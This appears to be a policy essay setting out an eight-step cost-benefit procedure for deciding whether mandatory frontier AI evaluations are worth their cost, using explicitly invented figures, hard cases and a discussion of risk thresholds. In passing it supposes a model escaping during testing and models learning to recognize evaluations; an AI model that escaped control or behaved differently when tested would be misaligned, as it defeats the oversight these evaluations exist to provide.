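A written finding that an evaluation's cost is "not excessive" should let a critic see which assumption to challenge. The eight steps below would produce such a finding. Most of them come from the literature, but their combination and order are new, and nobody has tried them on a real regulation.

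| Step | What the finding should state | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Cost | Everything given up, with a range | Ordinary cost-benefit analysis |
| 2. Break-even point | The risk reduction needed, and why it is plausible | Sunstein and Circular A-4 |
| 3. Worst loss | Whether the verdict changes if the loss is ten times larger or smaller | Nordhaus's work on tail dominance, though the factor of ten is chosen here |
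| 4. Use of results | Which results would change a decision | Value of information |
| 5. Alternatives | Whether a cheaper or larger test would be better | Circular A-4 and EU proportionality |
| 6. Danger from testing | Large losses that the evaluation could cause | Weitzman |
| 7. Remaining doubt | Who bears it, and why | Legal burdens of proof, though the division is proposed here |
| 8. Review | The date or event that reopens the decision | Work on waiting and learning, though the triggers are proposed here |

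*1. Adding up the cost.* Suppose a government wants to require evaluations of about 20 frontier models a year. The figures are invented, but the direct costs are high compared with the published estimates.

| Item | Yearly cost |
|---|---|
| Computing, staff and outside evaluators, at $5 million per model | $100 million |
| Studies with human participants | $20 million |
| Secure facilities for testing | $30 million |
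| The regulator's own staff | $50 million |
| Benefits lost to delayed releases | $300 million |
| Total | $500 million |

The cost of delay is the largest and least certain item. If it were three times as high, the total would be $1.1 billion, so the finding should give a range.

*2. Find the break-even point.* Suppose the worst plausible disaster would cost $10 trillion, equivalent to about 700,000 deaths at the Department of Transportation's rate. The evaluations are worth their cost if they lower the yearly chance of this disaster by at least

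$500 million ÷ $10 trillion = 1 in 20,000

The reduction is the chance of disaster multiplied by the share of that chance that the evaluations remove.

| Share of the risk removed | Yearly chance of disaster at which the evaluations break even |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10% | 1 in 2,000 |
| 1% | 1 in 200 |

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel estimated a 0.08% to 1% chance, depending on the rate of progress, that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2030. Spread over five years, that is between 1 in 6,250 and 1 in 500 a year. Such a catastrophe would cost far more than $10 trillion, so the chance of losing at least $10 trillion should be higher than these figures.

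Suppose the regulator estimates a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe each year and expects the evaluations to remove a tenth of that risk. The evaluations would then lower the annual risk by 1 in 10,000, which is worth $1 billion a year, twice their cost. The second estimate is weaker because nobody has measured how much risk evaluations remove.

*3. Change the worst loss.* The effect of assuming a larger or smaller disaster depends on whether its probability changes too.

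| Worst loss | Yearly benefit if the risk reduction stays at 1 in 10,000 | Yearly benefit if a disaster ten times worse is ten times rarer |
|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion | $100 million | $1 billion |
| $10 trillion | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| $100 trillion | $10 billion | $1 billion |

The evaluations fail only in the top row of the middle column, so the regulator should make the finding conditional. If the evaluations reduce the risk by 1 in 10,000, they pass only if the worst loss is at least $5 trillion. If the benefit keeps growing as the analyst considers worse disasters, which is called tail dominance, the regulator has to defend an upper limit on the loss.

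*4. Ask what the results would change.* The rule should specify in advance which results would make a developer withhold a model, repair it or restrict who can use it. The $1 billion benefit assumes that developers always act on a bad result. If they ignored half the bad results, the benefit might fall to $500 million and the evaluations would just break even. If they ignored all of them, any cost would be too high.

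*5. Comparing a cheaper test.* Suppose the government could run quick tests on every model and reserve full evaluations for the five with the most worrying results. This would cost $100 million a year and achieve 80% of the risk reduction.

| | Yearly cost | Yearly benefit | Benefit minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller program | $100 million | $800 million | $700 million |
| Full program | $500 million | $1 billion | $500 million |
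| Extra testing in the full program | $400 million | $200 million | −$200 million |

The full program passes a break-even test, but the extra $400 million it costs over the smaller program buys only $200 million of benefit. An official who never looked at the smaller program would miss this. The regulator should also price a program larger than the one proposed, to avoid repeating the Justice Department's mistake.

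*6. Look for large losses on the cost side.* A model might escape during a test, or a delay might let a careless rival take the lead. The smaller program's expected benefits exceed its costs by $700 million, so it would still be worthwhile if it raised the yearly chance of the same $10 trillion disaster by up to about 1 in 14,300. The regulator has to judge whether the added risk is below that level, as it judged the benefit. If it allows for a $100 trillion disaster when counting benefits, it must do so when counting costs too.

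*7. Stating who bears the remaining doubt.* The developer should bear doubt about how dangerous its model is, because it knows the model best and profits from the release, while most of the people at risk never agreed to the risk. The regulator should bear doubt about whether the test works, because it chose the test.

The choice of standard can reverse which program is preferred. The larger program costs an extra $400 million, twice the value of its added benefit, so a gross disproportion standard with a factor of 3 or 10 would require developers to run it. But that standard is meant to stop businesses from saving money by putting other people at risk, and much of the cost here is delay, which also harms customers and patients. Ordinary balancing seems fairer for the extra testing, and it would keep the smaller program in place.

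*8. Set a date or event for review.* AI changes quickly, so a year seems a reasonable maximum. The regulator should reopen the question sooner if a developer trains a much more capable model, a serious accident happens or researchers find that models can recognize the test. Reviews can also reduce costs. Livermore reports that when the Obama administration told agencies to re-examine their existing rules, many found and adopted changes that saved substantial sums. The regulator should also specify in the finding what happens to the test if nobody does the review. An expensive test should probably lapse, but a cheap one could continue.

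The result could be a single paragraph:

The smaller program costs about $100 million a year, so it is worthwhile if it lowers the yearly chance of a $10 trillion disaster by at least 1 in 100,000. The agency expects it to lower that chance by about 1 in 12,500, because the tests caught most of the models that researchers had deliberately made dangerous and developers must withhold any model that fails. Nobody has measured this reduction directly. The agency would change its mind if the worst loss were below $1.25 trillion, or if testing added more than about 1 in 14,300 to the yearly risk. It will review the program within a year, or after any serious accident.

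### Hard cases

Suppose a $50,000 test consists of asking a model whether it would help with an attack, and every model answers no. The test has no benefit because its result never changes a decision. It is therefore not worth $50,000, even though lowering the risk of a $10 trillion loss by only 1 in 200 million would justify that price. The test might also do harm. If passing it persuaded a developer to drop a real safeguard, and this raised the chance of disaster by 1 in 1 million, the expected loss would rise by $10 million, or 200 times the price of the test. Before requiring any test, a regulator should see evidence that it can detect a dangerous model.

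**Suppose a good test would delay a release by three months.** For a company of Anthropic's size, delaying a model that would add 10% to revenue costs about $129 million a week, or $1.7 billion over 13 weeks. If early results suggest a 1 in 2,000 chance that the model would cause a $10 trillion disaster, and the test would prevent 80% of such disasters, its expected benefit is $4 billion. The test is then worth its cost, provided that lost revenue is a fair measure of what society loses from the delay.

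A three-week test might still be better. If it prevented 70% of such disasters, it would be worth $3.5 billion and cost about $390 million. The other ten weeks would cost $1.3 billion and add only $500 million of benefit. If the early results had suggested a chance of 1 in 100,000, the full test would be worth just $80 million, and a three-month delay would be excessive. A long delay is therefore justified only when there is already some evidence of danger.

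**A small developer.** A $3 million evaluation costs a company with $20 million in revenue 15% of that revenue. However, the possible damage depends on the model rather than the company's size. If a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion, the evaluation breaks even if it lowers the risk by 1 in 3.3 million. If paying for the evaluation would put the company out of business and cost its customers $50 million, the required reduction rises to about 1 in 190,000.

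The hardship is a better argument for changing who pays than for skipping the test. If the government paid the $3 million, society would still bear that cost but would avoid losing the company. The small developer has a stronger objection if its model is weaker than one that evaluators have already found safe, because a new test would then be unlikely to change any decision.

Some critics may never be satisfied with the amount of testing, since more trials could always reveal a rarer failure. Suppose a model carries an expected loss of $1 billion, each round of testing halves the remaining expected loss, and each round costs ten times as much as the last.

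| Round | Cost | Expected loss removed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 million | $500 million |
| 2 | $10 million | $250 million |
| 3 | $100 million | $125 million |
| 4 | $1 billion | $63 million |

The regulator should stop after the third round, even though the fourth would find something. Anyone who wants the fourth round should explain why it would remove more risk than the table shows. If they can't name any result that would satisfy them, they want a ban and should argue for one.

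### Limits on risk instead of balancing

A regulator could avoid weighing costs by setting a maximum risk and requiring every developer to stay below it. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI*, distinguish two ways to do this. A risk threshold limits the chance of a stated harm. For example, a regulator might prohibit any model that adds more than a set number of percentage points to the chance that criminals cause a given amount of damage. A capability threshold limits what a model can do, such as guiding a beginner through making a pathogen.

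They consider risk thresholds more principled than capability thresholds but harder to check. They therefore recommend that companies use risk thresholds to help choose capability thresholds, then base decisions mainly on the capability thresholds. Developers who sign the EU's 2025 code of practice similarly define tiers of risk by what their models can do, and may add estimates of the risk itself.

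A threshold has advantages. Developers know the standard in advance, a company can't escape it by showing that safety is expensive, and nobody has to put a price on a life. Farber lists a version of this idea, keeping the odds of specified bad outcomes below a set level, among the alternatives to break-even analysis.

But somebody still has to choose the level. Phillips-Robins argues that this leads back to balancing, because the right level depends on the danger. He suggests that a 0.01% risk of an accident at a nuclear plant might be acceptable, while a 0.001% risk of a new pathogen escaping from a lab might not. The difference depends on how much harm each would do and what people gain by running the risk.

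A fixed limit can also fail to require a worthwhile precaution when the risk is just below the limit. Suppose the limit is a 1 in 100,000 chance of a $10 trillion disaster, and a model has a 1 in 110,000 chance of causing one. The developer could halve the risk for $1 million, which would reduce the expected loss by about $45 million, but the limit doesn't require the developer to do so. Like a cutoff for small probabilities, a limit on each model also lets the total risk grow with the number of models.

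British safety regulators combine the two approaches. They treat some risks as unacceptable almost regardless of the benefits, and below that level they require further precautions unless the cost is grossly disproportionate. For AI, a capability threshold could determine when a developer must stop or add safeguards, and a cost-benefit judgment could determine how much to spend on finding out whether a model has crossed it. The developer couldn't use that judgment to excuse releasing a model that had failed the evaluation.

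### Can a procedure dress up a guess?

Farber warns that break-even analysis may create undue confidence in highly subjective decisions. The worked example is open to this criticism. The full program's benefit is twice its cost if it removes a tenth of the risk, but only $100 million, a fifth of its cost, if it removes a hundredth. An official who wanted either result could choose the share that produced it and then honestly complete all eight steps.

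The bias can be unintentional. Farber describes how groups suppress doubts, and how people look for evidence that supports their views and undervalue losses that seem far away. An agency that has approved many projects without an accident may come to treat the risk as negligible. A regulator who has watched 50 AI models pass their tests could easily make the same mistake.

Anyone who judges the cost has to make this guess, even without the procedure. The procedure helps only if other people can challenge the guess. Farber suggests surveying a wide group of experts instead of relying on an agency's own staff, which would make groupthink less likely. The regulator could ask the experts how much of the risk an evaluation would remove, and tell them the break-even point only afterwards so that they can't aim for it.

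The wording of the finding should then reflect how much the experts agree. If the chance of disaster is 1 in 1,000 a year, the smaller program breaks even when it removes 1% of the risk. If the experts' estimates of that reduction ran from 2% to 20%, the regulator could fairly call the cost "not excessive". If they ran from 0.1% to 20%, some experts would think the program worthwhile and others would not. The regulator could still require the evaluations, but should write only that nobody has shown the cost to be excessive. This weaker statement depends on the regulator's reasons for deciding doubtful cases against developers.
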